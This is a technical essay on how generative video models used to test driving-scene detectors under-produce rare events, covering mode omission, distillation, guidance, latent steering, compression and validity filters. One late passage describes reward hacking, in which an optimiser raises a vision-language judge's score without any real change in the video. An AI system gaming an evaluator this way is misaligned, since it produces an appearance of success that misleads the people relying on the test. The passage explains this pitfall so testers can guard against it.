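A low count of people in generated images could mean that the generator leaves them out, or that it draws them too badly for the segmentation network to label. To find out which, Bau and colleagues took real photographs containing the missing objects and looked for the closest image that the generator could make. Searching over z directly doesn't work well for a 15-layer network because the search gets stuck, so they used a method they call layer inversion. They split the generator into early layers, which turn z into an intermediate representation r, and later layers, which turn r into an image. Then they searched for the r that best rebuilt the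 photograph. The later layers can make every image that the whole generator can, so if they can't draw an object, the whole generator can't either.

That logic holds only if the search for r finds the best answer. Bau and colleagues tested the method on images the generator had made, where a perfect answer exists, and rebuilt them almost exactly. Their search stayed close to values of r that the early layers would produce, so a failed reconstruction is strong evidence but not proof. A successful reconstruction doesn't show that the whole generator draws an object, because the later layers may be able to draw objects that the whole generator never does.

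In the reconstructions, the generator left out large human figures and filled in the scene behind them without smears or distorted shapes. The bedroom generator turned a dining table with a white cloth into something like a bed with a white sheet.

Rarity doesn't explain which objects a generator neglects. Bau and colleagues point out that the church generator neglected people, although they are more common in the training photographs than fountains, which it drew more faithfully. This is presumably because people are harder to draw. It is a problem for testing detectors, because people are the most important thing for a detector to find.

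The loss is also very hard to notice. A generated street without pedestrians looks like an ordinary empty street. The image is valid, so a validity filter should accept it, the detector correctly reports no pedestrian, and the test counts as a pass. Someone looking through the images would have to notice that something is missing from thousands of pictures, and Li and Malik doubt that human memory is good enough for this. A tester can only find the gap by comparing the output with real data, for instance with the recall and coverage scores that researchers have since developed.

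These were small GANs by today's standards, each trained on one type of scene, so their numbers say little about a 2026 driving generator.

### Why diffusion models omit less

Diffusion models train without a discriminator. In flow matching, a common form of diffusion training, the program takes a training image x₀, mixes it with random noise ε to get x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + tε for a random t between 0 and 1, and trains a network v to predict the direction from image to noise:

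loss = E‖v(x_t, t, c) − (ε − x₀)‖².

The loss is averaged over training images, whereas a GAN's generator is updated using generated images. If one clip in a thousand shows an overturned lorry, about one training example in a thousand does too, and a network that ignores overturned lorries has a higher loss on each of those examples. The training signal for a rare kind of scene is therefore weak, but it never falls to zero.

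Diffusion models also fit separate modes better, because many small steps can combine into a very steep map. If each of 50 steps stretched distances by a factor of 1.2, the whole chain would stretch them by a factor of about 9,000. Salmona and colleagues found in experiments that diffusion models fitted separate modes while the network itself stayed fairly smooth, and that GANs and variational autoencoders had difficulty fitting them.

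### Distillation for interactive simulation

Diffusion models are slow because they take many steps. This matters most in closed-loop simulation, where the car's software reacts to each generated image and its reaction determines the next one. Engineers therefore use distillation, training a fast "student" model to produce in a few steps what the slow "teacher" produces in many. *HelloWorld* (2026) describes a driving generator that went from 20 steps to 4, which cut denoising time from 305.3 to 30.8 seconds. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) presents a two-step model that generates 68 frames per second on a single GPU, and *ZYT-World* (2026) presents a one-step model.

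All three use distribution matching distillation (DMD), as do *CausalDrive* (2026), *HorizonDrive* (2026) and *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026). In DMD, the student generates a video and the training program adds noise to it. Two networks then estimate the clean video. One is the frozen teacher, and the other trains continually on the student's output. The difference between their estimates points toward videos that are more probable under the teacher than under the student, and the update moves the student's output in that direction.

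This procedure approximately minimises the reverse KL divergence from student to teacher. Every video in the calculation comes from the student, so the problem with lorries and the discriminator returns. *Data-Forcing Distillation* (2026) points out that if the student drops a mode, the loss there is zero and so is the gradient that could restore it. Some recipes add a discriminator that compares the student's output with real data, as *CausalDrive* does to keep road textures sharp. *Data-Forcing Distillation* considers this only a partial remedy because adversarial training is unstable.

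*A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much diversity general image generators lose through distillation. It uses ten images for each of 100 prompts and scores diversity as 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of images for the same prompt. Distillation with DMD lowered the score by about a fifth for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, from 0.269 to 0.214, and by about a sixth for version 3.5, from 0.283 to 0.236.

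Narrow coverage does more harm as a search draws more samples. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models*, measured the chance that at least one of k images meets a prompt's requirements. As with Vista's collisions, extra draws help only on prompts where the model sometimes succeeds. Suppose one model always succeeds on half the prompts and never on the rest, while another succeeds 30% of the time on every prompt. With one image per prompt, the narrow model's success rate is 50% and the broad model's is 30%. With eight, the narrow model stays at 50% and the broad one reaches 94%.

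Wang and colleagues compared five student models with their teachers on four benchmarks, drawing 256 images per prompt. Every student scored higher than its teacher with one image per prompt, but the teacher overtook the student in 16 of the 20 comparisons as the number of images grew. Developers usually report scores for one image per prompt, so a student can appear better than its teacher but be worse for a search that draws many images.

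Those students differed in many ways, so Wang and colleagues also distilled one teacher, FLUX.1-dev, into the same four-step design with three different losses. The student trained with DMD and a discriminator gained coverage early in training and then lost it. The one trained mainly with a discriminator ended up with more coverage than the teacher for up to 16 images and less at 32 and 64. The third, trained with MeanFlow, had more coverage than the teacher throughout. MeanFlow teaches the student the teacher's average direction of movement from noise to image, so both should turn a given noise input into roughly the same image. If the teacher turns some inputs into a rare scene, the loss pushes the student to do the same.

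Few-step video models showed a similar split. Two students trained with distribution matching scored above their teacher when there were few videos per prompt, but fell behind as the number grew. One of them used Self Forcing, the training scheme behind *NVIDIA OmniDreams*. A student trained for consistency, which also has to follow the teacher's path from noise to video, started with lower scores but tended to catch up on matching the prompt. Two of the driving models, *HelloWorld* and *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0*, begin with consistency distillation and then apply distribution matching distillation (DMD), so they end with the stage that narrows the output.

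I expect some of this loss in driving simulators, but its size is uncertain because the measurements above come from models that receive only a text prompt, and a driving simulator receives far more. *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, for example, starts from a real image and follows a map with a box for every road user. If the tester puts a cyclist in the map, the student has to draw something in that box, but it can still lose variety in whatever the map leaves open, such as clothing, posture or the load on the bicycle. A student that always draws the most typical cyclist would never produce the cyclists with large loads that the detector misses.

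The distillation data may narrow the output further. NVIDIA's researchers distilled on 58,000 videos from a corpus of more than a million clips. They chose high-quality, difficult scenes with dense traffic and varied lighting, which probably helps in cities, but the model isn't trained at this stage on any rare kind of scene that the selection left out.

Much of the lost variety seems to be recoverable. Gandikota and Bau (2025), in *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, found that small add-on networks trained to control a teacher, for instance to change a person's age, also worked in its students without retraining. So the students still represent these concepts, even though their images vary less. They then had the teacher perform only the first step and the student the rest. This combination had a Fréchet inception distance (a measure of how far generated images are from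 real ones overall, where lower is better) of 10.79, compared with 12.74 for the teacher alone and 15.52 for the student alone.

Tang and colleagues saw the same pattern. Replacing the student's first step with the teacher's raised their diversity score from 0.214 to 0.312, above the teacher's own 0.269. That high a score calls for caution, because images can also differ more by being wrong in more ways. They then trained a tiny correction to the student's first step, which reached 0.294 but slightly worsened two of the quality scores. *sDMD* (Kim, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to the distillation loss that compares whole batches of student and teacher output, and reports more diverse samples than the usual method gives.

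A tester who has both models can also check directly by running part of the search on the teacher, which takes about ten times as much denoising time per clip as the student at the speeds in *HelloWorld*. If a failure turns up on the teacher but not in a much longer search on the student, that suggests distillation removed it.

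## Rare events generated too seldom

A generator can produce a kind of scene, but too rarely for a search to find it. In the example with four scene kinds, cyclists with large loads make up 0.9% of real driving but only 0.3% of the generator's output. The shortage starts in training, and the settings engineers use to get good-looking images usually make it worse.

### How a diffusion model learns and samples

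Besides flow matching, a common way to train a diffusion model is to have it predict noise. The training program takes an image x₀ and mixes it with Gaussian noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε.

The number ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 at the lowest noise level, where the picture is nearly clean, to almost 0 at the highest level T, where only noise remains. A network called the denoiser, ε_θ, receives x_t, the noise level t and the conditioning input c. Training adjusts it to lower

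loss = E‖ε_θ(x_t, t, c) − ε‖².

Sampling runs in the other direction:

1. The program draws pure Gaussian noise, x_T, which is the latent input.
2. The denoiser estimates the noise in the current image.
3. The program removes a small part of that noise. In the random version of the procedure it also adds a little fresh noise.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, often 20 to 50 times, until a clean image remains.

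The deterministic version adds no fresh noise, so x_T alone fixes the finished image.

As in flow matching, rare scenes add little to this loss. If overturned lorries appear in one in a thousand training images and the denoiser's squared error is ten times as large on those images, the average loss rises by less than 1%.

Small errors can still determine whether a lorry appears. In the first sampling steps, the image is almost pure noise, which fits every kind of scene about equally well. The best possible denoiser then returns an average over all scenes, and those with lorries contribute about a thousandth of it. A trained network's errors can easily be larger than this contribution.

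*Boost-and-Skip* (Kim and Ye, 2025) shows the effect on a toy dataset of points on two concentric circles, one with ten times as many points as the other. Standard diffusion sampling gave the sparser circle even less than its true share. The imbalance between cars and ambulances in nuScenes is much larger than ten to one, but a two-dimensional toy dataset can't show how large the shortfall would be in a driving generator.

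Conditioning inputs have the same problem. Ruan, Ni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not All Thats Rare Is Lost* that the denoiser's estimates are unreliable for a prompt that matches almost no training images. A tester who asks for a rare object therefore has to rely on these estimates.

### Guidance makes typical images more typical

Engineers rarely sample a diffusion model with the plain denoiser, because the images follow the prompt too loosely. They use classifier-free guidance instead. During training, the program sometimes removes the conditioning input, so that one network learns to denoise both with it and without it (written ∅). At each sampling step, the program computes both estimates and exaggerates the difference:

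ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅) + ω · (ε_θ(x_t, t, c) − ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅)).

Setting ω = 1 gives the plain conditional estimate. *STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) used ω = 2.5 for the driving generator Vista, and *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used ω = 5 for Stable Diffusion 3.5.

Guidance roughly replaces the distribution p(x | c) with one proportional to p(x) · p(c | x)^ω, so a larger ω more strongly favours images that fit the prompt unusually well. Suppose one in ten training images captioned "a cyclist" shows a large load, and an image with a load is half as likely to have that caption as one without, because people write "courier" instead. Each increase of ω by 1 then halves the odds of a load, so the share of loaded cyclists falls from 10% at ω = 1 to 3.8% at 2.5 and 0.7% at 5.

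These figures are approximate, since guided sampling doesn't draw exactly from the sharpened distribution. Um and colleagues prove the corresponding point for a related method, which divides the denoiser's output by a constant called the temperature.

*Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models* (Singh, Verma and Ojha, 2026) describes the same narrowing in classifier guidance, an older method that uses a separate classifier to push each image toward the requested class. Samples cluster around typical members of the class, and rare members appear too seldom.

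Guidance makes the generated pedestrians more ordinary, but a tester can't simply turn it off, because the generator would then leave out requested pedestrians more often, and each omission would count as a false miss.

### Thin tails

Generators also have trouble with extreme amounts of something familiar, such as a very large crowd. Part of the reason is mathematical. Let f be a measurement on the generated image, and suppose that moving the latent input z by a distance δ changes f by at most Lδ. Because z is Gaussian,

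P(f(z) ≥ mean + r) ≤ exp(−r² / (2L²)),

however many numbers z contains. The chance of an extreme value therefore falls at least as fast as the tail of a bell curve.

Many real quantities have much heavier tails. Suppose f measures crowd size, as the image area that people cover, in units of one distant pedestrian. Let the share of real scenes with a crowd larger than x be 1/x³ for x ≥ 1, which gives a mean of 1.5. A generator with the same mean faces these limits:

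| Crowd size x | Real share above x | Upper limit for a generator with L = 1 | Smallest L that could match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0.1% | about 2 in 10¹⁶ | 2.3 |
| 100 | 0.0001% | practically zero | 18.7 |

No fixed L is enough for every x. As with separate modes, the limit is tighter for GANs than for diffusion models. In diffusion models, the denoiser's errors probably matter more than this limit for moderately rare events.

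### How many samples a rare failure takes

As with recorded scenes, the chance that n independent samples all lack an event of probability g is (1 − g)ⁿ. A 95% chance of seeing the event at least once therefore requires n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − g) samples, or about 3/g when g is small. With only 1/g samples, the chance is about 63%. The same formula also gives an upper bound on the failure rate after a search that finds no failures.

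In the four-kind example, the detector misses 5% of loaded cyclists, causing 0.45 failures per 1,000 real scenes and 0.15 per 1,000 generated ones.

| Event | Probability per sample | Samples for a 95% chance of one |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded-cyclist failure, real scenes | 0.00045 | 6,700 |
| Loaded-cyclist failure, generated scenes | 0.00015 | 20,000 |
| Loaded-cyclist failure, generator always draws a loaded cyclist | 0.05 | 60 |
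| One-in-a-million event | 0.000001 | 3,000,000 |
| Overturned lorry, generated scenes | 0 | no number is enough |

At 10 seconds per video, one processor takes a little over two days to generate 20,000 samples and 347 days to generate three million. A thousand processors could generate the three million in about eight hours, so at that speed the wait depends on how many processors a company can afford.

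Ten seconds per video is fast. The slow model in *HelloWorld* spends 305 seconds on denoising alone, so three million videos would take 29 years on one machine. The distilled four-step version would need about three years, but this kind of distillation tends to narrow the output, which may reduce g and so increase the number of samples required.

The remedy in the third row of the table needs the fewest samples. If the tester asks for loaded cyclists and the generator produces one every time, the search needs 60 samples instead of 20,000.

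### Requesting rare things by name

Jiang and colleagues measured how well image generators follow unusual prompts, such as "a horned pelican". They used RareBench, a benchmark with 40 prompts in each of eight categories. A language model scored how well each image showed the unusual feature.

| Generator | Average of the eight categories | Lowest category |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 46.1 | 33.5 |
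| SDXL | 65.0 | 46.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 73.6 | 62.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 79.1 | 74.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 with Jiang and colleagues' method | 88.4 | 76.5 |

*Higher scores are better.*

Image generators have improved a great deal at this, and the best ones of 2026 probably do better than Stable Diffusion 3.5, which dates from 2024. But test pipelines don't always use recent models. The 2026 street-scene search by Weissl and colleagues uses Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has the lowest scores in the table. The model's extra training on road scenes should help with ordinary traffic but may not help with rare objects.

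Jiang and colleagues blame the remaining errors on training that ties objects to their usual attributes. Their method uses two prompts, a rare one such as "a hairy octopus" and a common one such as "an octopus". At each step the program adds an extra term to the guided estimate:

s · (ε_θ(x_t, t, rare) − ε_θ(x_t, t, common)).

The difference isolates the contribution of "hairy", and s amplifies it. A large s distorts the octopus, so the program also feeds in an outline from a picture of an ordinary octopus between 10% and 90% of the way through denoising. The scores were best at s = 5, and at s = 9 the octopus became a blur. A tester would have to watch for blurring, because a detector that misses a blurred shape may be right.

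An earlier method, Rare-to-Frequent, starts denoising with a more common prompt, such as "a horned animal", and later switches to "a horned elephant". If it switches too early, the horns may be missing, and if it switches too late, the animal may not become an elephant. Ruan and colleagues compare the denoiser's estimates for the two prompts and switch once the estimates differ by less than a set fraction.

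They report better pictures than the earlier method, but the gains from such methods can be small. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, Rare-to-Frequent raised Stable Diffusion 3.0's average score only from 73.6 to 75.1. Each team tested its own method against its rivals', so the rankings warrant some caution.

All these methods need someone to think of the rare thing first, as the adaptation to tree-hauling trucks did. The scores also don't measure how often the generator would produce a horned pelican unprompted.

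### Sampling the unlikely images on purpose

Minority sampling changes the sampling procedure so that the model more often produces images to which it assigns a low probability, without anyone having to name the event. The simplest method divides the denoiser's output by a temperature above 1, which should flatten the distribution. In the two-circle toy example, this produced points on neither circle, because the altered steps moved samples into regions where the denoiser had never been trained.

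Boost-and-Skip, the method of Um and colleagues, leaves the denoiser alone and makes two changes to the start:

1. It draws the starting noise with a standard deviation γ greater than 1, which favours unusual starting points.
2. It skips the first few denoising steps, so that the unusual start still influences the result.

A simple case shows why both changes are necessary. If the real data are Gaussian with variance 1, the generated variance is

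1 + α² · (γ² − 1),

where α is the fraction of the original image that survives at the noise level where sampling begins. With γ = 3 and no skipping, α might be 0.01, and the variance is 1.0008, which is practically unchanged. Skipping to a level where α = 0.2 gives a variance of 1.32. Values more than four standard deviations from the mean then appear about eight times as often as before.

The boosted noise would normally leave errors in the picture, so Um and colleagues use the random version of sampling, which repeatedly adds a little fresh noise and lets the denoiser gradually correct the errors. In the two-circle toy, only the combination of boosting, skipping and random sampling produced extra points on the sparse circle. On small ImageNet pictures, they report results competitive with the best guided method for minority images, in 65% less time and with less than a quarter of the memory.

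Singh and colleagues reverse classifier guidance. At each step, their sampler pushes the noisy image away from images the classifier scores as typical of the class. To keep the picture realistic, it also pushes the denoiser's current prediction of the clean image toward the class. A stronger first push gives more variety but worse pictures, and a stronger second push does the opposite. On 64 × 64 ImageNet pictures, the method covered more of the real images than the unmodified sampler, with a similar Fréchet inception distance.

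Both methods search for images with a low probability under the model, but most improbable driving scenes are harmless, such as an odd shop front or a strange cloud. The images may be more varied, but a tester may still wait a long time for one that the detector fails on. As with guided search, the share of failures among the samples is also no longer an estimate of the failure rate.

### Steering the latent input

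Seo and colleagues aim directly at a named event. Their method, StressDream, works on world models with deterministic sampling, where the starting images, the vehicle's path and the latent input together determine the video. For a fixed start and path, it changes the latent input until the event appears:

1. The program draws a random latent input and generates a video.
2. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about videos, receives the video and a question such as whether a collision occurs. The score is log p(yes) − log p(no), the difference between its log-probabilities for the two answers.
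3. The program computes how each part of the video should change to raise the score, and moves the latent input in the corresponding direction. Exact gradients would require working back through all 50 denoising steps, so it uses the gradient at the finished video as a stand-in.
4. It repeats this 20 times for driving videos and 10 times for robot arms.

Without a further constraint, step 3 produces latent inputs unlike any the generator trained on, and the videos become incoherent. Seo and colleagues therefore add three penalties that keep the latent input typical of Gaussian noise. The first is (‖z‖ − √D)², because a vector of D random Gaussian numbers nearly always has a Euclidean length close to √D. The second penalises correlations between the numbers, and the third penalises patterns that favour some spatial frequencies over others.

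Seo and colleagues tested the constraint on a toy car in a small video world. The car's steering reverses at random 20% of the time, so they could compute which of 5,000 test drives can end in a forbidden zone. With the constraint, the method found most of the possible failures and raised few false alarms. Without it, the method generated impossible failures for many safe drives. A score of the generated images' distance from the training data was 167 for ordinary samples, 172 with the constraint and 697 without it.

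For their main result, Seo and colleagues collected 100 recorded robot-arm failures, such as spilled coffee beans, and gave the generator the starting images and arm movements from each. Ordinary sampling reproduced a failure in 54% of cases, and StressDream did so in 94%.

The method also produced failures for some movements that had succeeded in reality. Seo and colleagues argue that many of these were risky and had succeeded by luck. Their follow-up supports this. When they retrained a robot's control model with a tenth of the usual weight on the demonstrations that failed under steering, its success rate was 71%, compared with 39% when all demonstrations counted equally. But some of the flagged movements may have been safe, and in a test of a perception system, those would be false alarms.

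The evidence is thinner for driving. Seo and colleagues measured how well the videos matched a description of the event, but not how many real events the method recovered. On five examples of rare events, 20 steps of steering gave better matches than the best of 40 random videos. Each video takes several minutes to generate, so one steered search takes an hour or more, which is still short compared with a random search for a one-in-a-million event.

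The constraint can still allow latent inputs that the generator would almost never draw. Vista's latent input has 921,600 numbers, so its Euclidean length is almost always within a few units of 960. Suppose an event occurs only when the latent input lies at least six standard deviations out in one particular direction, which happens about once in a billion draws. Moving the input that far changes its length by about 0.02, far less than the ordinary variation of 0.7, and the other two penalties would probably fail to detect the change as well. A successful search therefore shows that the generator can produce the event, but not how often it does.

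### Improbable or absent

A steered search can help distinguish an event that the generator seldom produces from one it never produces. Seo and colleagues steered two versions of Vista toward collisions. They used the released model and a version they had trained further on driving data that included Nexar, a collection of dashcam videos of collisions.

Even with steering, the released model's videos matched the description of a collision less well than unsteered videos from the second model. In one example from the released model, the other vehicle vanished before impact, much like the van in the Wisconsin accident study. This is what one would expect from survivorship bias in the logs. More samples or a better search would do little to help the released model generate collisions, but about 14,000 training steps on suitable data made it possible to generate them.

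Collisions are not entirely absent from the released Vista's output. The Wisconsin researchers got them in 9% of accident scenes when they started half a second before impact. Seo and colleagues started up to 2.5 seconds earlier and got none, even with steering.

A failed steered search doesn't prove that the model can't generate an event, because the method only explores near its starting point. Two random latent inputs for Vista lie about 1,360 apart, and Seo and colleagues report that their optimised inputs moved only a small fraction of that distance. A tester should therefore repeat the search from many random starts. If the event turns up in some of them, the model can generate it but rarely does, and more searching will find more examples. If it never turns up, adding training data is probably more useful than searching further.

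The vision-language model is another possible source of error. An optimiser can raise the model's score without a real change in the video, which researchers call reward hacking. Seo and colleagues report that this happened only occasionally, and they used separate models to judge the driving results. A tester who replaced the vision-language model with the detector's own error, to search for misses directly, should expect more reward hacking, because such a search is good at finding small patterns that fool a network.

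### Retraining on generated images

Rare scenes can become rarer with each new generator if its training data include images from the previous one. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) studied this over six rounds of retraining in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*. In most of their experiments, each round used 128 training examples, of which a fixed number were real and the rest came from the previous generator, some with added noise.

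On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes and accessories, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags after six rounds, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. A tester who only counted bags would have missed this drop. Noise had pushed images of other things into the bag category and typical bags away from its centre.

Real data slow the loss of rare kinds. In a two-dimensional toy problem, Zhang and colleagues counted a run as failed if the last generator gave the centre of the rare kind less than half its real share. To keep the risk of failure at 20%, the rare kind had to make up about 3% to 4% of the real data with 40 real examples per round, and 6% to 7% with 28. These figures are forecasts, and separate runs of the full six rounds agreed with both.

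The forecasts need only single rounds of training, so they take much less compute than running the whole chain. They were off by 2.6 percentage points on average for the main diffusion model, but by 16 for another common way of sampling from a diffusion model, where the damage kept growing from round to round.

For a rare kind of example, the number of examples probably matters more than the size of the whole training set, even when comparing a set of 128 with the millions of clips that driving generators learn from. A kind with a 5% share has about six examples in a set of 128, more than the number of tree-hauling truck clips that Cheng and colleagues found. If the next generator learned partly from the output of one that seldom generates such trucks, the few real clips would make up an even smaller share of its training data.

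## Limits set by controls, image compression and filters

Rare scenes can be missing from a test even when the generator has learned them in the right proportion. The tester can only request what the controls can describe. Most current generators also work on a compressed version of the image, which loses small features. The search usually covers only a limited range of latent inputs, and a validity filter then discards some of the results.

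### What the controls can ask for

NVIDIA published the controls of *NVIDIA OmniDreams* in unusual detail. A user can set three things:

- the first image of the video,
- a text prompt, which mainly controls weather, light and time of day,
- a control video, which shows the road and its users as simple coloured shapes, seen from the camera as the car moves along its path.

The control video contains lane lines, road boundaries, stop lines, crosswalks, road markings, poles, traffic lights and signs. NVIDIA's researchers drew vehicles, pedestrians and other vulnerable road users as 3D boxes, shaded to show which way they face.

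The boxes and map can't express many hazards. A mattress lying in the lane has no box class, and a vehicle box of the same size would specify a very flat car. A box around an overturned lorry gives its position, size and heading but not which side is up, so it looks like a box around a low, wide vehicle. A sinkhole is neither a road user nor a map element.

Other driving generators have similar limits. *HelloWorld* colours each box by class, and its developers warn that the classes must match those used in training. A tester can't add deer by giving them a new colour, because the network hasn't learned what that colour means. NVIDIA's *World Scenario Video Generation* likewise lists boxes only for vehicles and pedestrians in the control videos for Cosmos-Transfer2.5, a related model.

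A generator's class list often comes from a dataset's labels. Waymo's public driving dataset has boxes for vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs. Its pixel labels cover 28 categories, which Waymo says include ground animals and birds. So a deer can appear in the recordings, and even be labeled, but users can't request one from a generator controlled by the boxes.

The number of objects can also be a problem. *MAD* (2026), another driving generator, trained its object control on at most five moving boxes per video. A tester who placed thirty pedestrians at a crossing would be giving the model an input unlike any it was trained on.

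Users can request things outside the class list with a free-text prompt. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (Ren, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows videos from an earlier NVIDIA generator that follow both a control video and a prompt. The prompts include a moose crossing a snowy street and a fire engulfing the houses on both sides of the road. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such requests work.

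A prompt also describes location poorly. "A moose crosses the road" doesn't fix the animal's distance, its size or the moment it appears. The usual failure rule compares the detector's boxes with a true box, which the prompt doesn't provide, so someone has to find the moose in the video, by eye or with a second model, to tell whether the detector missed it.

The captions used in training also limit the prompts. For *HelloWorld*, a vision-language model wrote each caption from three sampled frames. A child visible for half a second between two of those frames won't be in the caption, and a mattress 80 metres away probably won't be either. The generator then learns little from the driving data about how such things look from a car and has to rely on whatever it learned from general video.

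Automated pipelines may not even use the freedom that text prompts allow. When Ren and colleagues generate videos in bulk, a language model rewrites each original caption for seven conditions: golden hour, morning, night, rain, snow, sun and fog. It is told to keep everything else the same. This keeps the original boxes correct, but all seven videos from a recording show the same road users in the same places, so a moose would appear only if the recording contained one.

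The remaining control is the first image, which a tester can edit. NVIDIA's researchers found that inserting an uncommon object there often led to visual artefacts, because the object was missing from the control video. They then trained a variant of the model on control videos with the boxes of moving objects randomly removed, and it learned to keep objects moving plausibly without a box. Their evidence consists of example videos. The method suits objects that are in view from the start better than ones that appear later, for example from behind a parked van.

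### Small objects in a compressed image

Most current image and video generators are latent diffusion models. An autoencoder compresses the training images, the diffusion model learns to generate the compressed versions, and the autoencoder's decoder turns them back into images.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 normally makes images of 512 × 512 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 786,432 numbers. The compressed version is a 64 × 64 grid with four numbers per cell, or 16,384 numbers, which is one forty-eighth as many. Each cell represents a patch of 8 × 8 pixels.

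Consider a pedestrian 100 metres away, 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide. The front camera in *NVIDIA OmniDreams* covers 120 degrees with 1,280 pixels. If the pixels are spread evenly over the angle, the pedestrian is about 10 pixels tall and 3 wide. With the compression of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the following happens:

1. The figure covers about 30 pixels, usually within two cells, one above the other. The two cells contain 128 pixels.
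2. The encoder turns those 128 pixels, or 384 colour values, into eight numbers. The eight numbers have to describe the road, the wall behind it and the light as well as the person.
3. The decoder draws the patch again from the eight numbers, with some help from neighbouring cells. The result may be a person, but it may also be a dark upright smudge that could pass for a post.

Training penalizes the autoencoder very little for losing a small pedestrian. Much of its loss is an average error over the whole image, and a 30-pixel pedestrian covers about 0.003% of a 704 × 1,280 frame. If the pedestrian differs from the background by 50 brightness levels out of 255 and the decoder erases the figure, the frame's mean squared error rises by only 0.08. An image with no other fault would score about 59 decibels on the peak signal-to-noise ratio, the standard measure of reconstruction quality, while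 most autoencoders of this kind score below 40. Developers often add loss terms that reward sharp detail, but a sharp post in place of the person would score nearly as well on them.

Video models also compress time. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* represents eight frames as two compressed ones, so the same few numbers must represent a walking pedestrian's legs across four frames. Its single-camera version also compresses the control video, so the few-pixel-wide box used to request a distant pedestrian goes through a similar bottleneck.

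NVIDIA's researchers replaced the original decoder with a faster one and tested detectors on the generated videos. The average precision of BEVFormer, a published 3D vehicle detector, fell from 0.400 to 0.376, a loss of 6%, and a lane detector's F1 score fell from 0.828 to 0.813. These figures probably understate the loss for distant pedestrians, because vehicles are larger and the original decoder, which served as the baseline, is also imperfect.

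A tester can measure the loss for small objects without generating anything, by encoding and decoding real labelled images and running the detector on both versions. If the detector finds 20-pixel pedestrians equally often in both but misses many more of the 10-pixel ones in the decoded images, the generator is not useful for testing at distances where pedestrians appear that small.

Every generated image comes out of the decoder, so if the decoder can't draw a recognisable figure 10 pixels tall, no latent input or prompt will produce one. The later layers of a GAN similarly limited the whole network in the study by Bau and colleagues. A tester who requests such small pedestrians anyway will count smudges as pedestrians the detector missed. Setting a minimum size avoids this error but leaves the detector untested on a pedestrian 100 metres away, whom a car at 100 km/h reaches in 3.6 seconds.

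### Limits on the latent input

Searches often restrict the latent input to keep the images realistic. In GANs, truncation scales the latent code's distance from its average by a factor ψ, and a small ψ can make rare scenes far rarer. Suppose one direction of the code follows a bell curve and a rare feature appears only beyond three standard deviations on one side, which happens in 0.13% of random draws. With ψ = 0.6, the original code must lie beyond five standard deviations to produce the feature, which happens about once in 3.5 million draws, or nearly 5,000 times less often.

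To measure what testers gain from truncation, Merabishvili and colleagues used StyleGAN2 generators for three datasets of small images and searched at each truncation level until they had 25 images that changed a classifier's label. Two people who didn't know the truncation level then judged whether each image still showed the right class. The study measured variety as the average visual difference between the images that passed.

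| Pictures | Valid of 25, no truncation | Valid of 25, ψ = 0.6 | Variety, no truncation | Variety, ψ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 11 | 20 | 0.194 | 0.152 |
| Clothes (Fashion-MNIST) | 23 | 24 | 0.240 | 0.166 |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 13 | 17 | 0.424 | 0.383 |

Truncation clearly helped on digits. On clothes there was little room for improvement, and variety still fell by almost a third. Stronger truncation (ψ = 0.5) didn't reliably produce more valid images, though small differences mean little with 25 images per setting.

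Merabishvili and colleagues also tried an adaptive version, which starts each image without truncation and lowers ψ only until the image becomes acceptable. On digits, it needed 161 starting images to find 15 valid failures, and its variety of 0.252 was the highest of any setting. Without truncation, finding 11 valid failures took 504 starting images. On CIFAR-10, the adaptive version was barely better than no truncation. Truncating each image only as much as necessary still seems the better default. They caution that their results may not carry over to diffusion models, where guidance involves a similar trade-off.

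A milder restriction keeps each number in the latent input within a fixed range. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* applied it to variational autoencoders, GANs and Stable Diffusion 1.5 on five classification tasks. For each generator and task, an evolutionary search started from 100 images, changed their latent inputs for up to 250 rounds, and reset any number that left the range seen during training. The researchers then had 364 people judge the images that the classifier got wrong.

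They ran every search with a small initial step and with one ten times as large. For the diffusion model, the share of valid images barely changed on CIFAR-10 (60% and 62%) but fell from 39% to 23% on photographs of house numbers. Across all generators and tasks, they found no clear evidence that larger steps reduce validity, which they attribute partly to the fixed range. The benchmark didn't measure variety, so its results don't show how much the fixed range limited it.

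Limiting each number in the latent input to ±4 standard deviations probably reduces coverage very little. Stable Diffusion's latent input has 16,384 random numbers, and only about one of them falls outside these limits on a typical draw. Trimming it should hardly change the image. Because the limits are so loose, they also exclude few nonsensical inputs. A latent input in which every number equals 3 stays within them, although its length is 384 and that of real noise is almost always close to 128. The penalties that Seo and colleagues use would reject this input.

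### What validity filters throw away

An unfiltered search returns many meaningless failures, because garbling an image is one of the easiest ways to make a detector fail. In the benchmark's house-number test with the larger step, the diffusion model produced 95 images that the classifier got wrong. The human judges agreed that 22 of them showed a house number, and only 4 of those still showed the intended digit. Engineers will soon stop reading failure reports if so few are real.

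Many automatic filters measure how similar an image is to the training data. A common design trains a variational autoencoder on that data, uses it to rebuild each new image, and rejects the image if the rebuilt version differs too much from the original. Garbled images fail this test because the autoencoder has never seen anything like them, and a lorry lying on its side can fail for the same reason. The benchmark does not use such filters because they also do not check whether an image still shows what it should.

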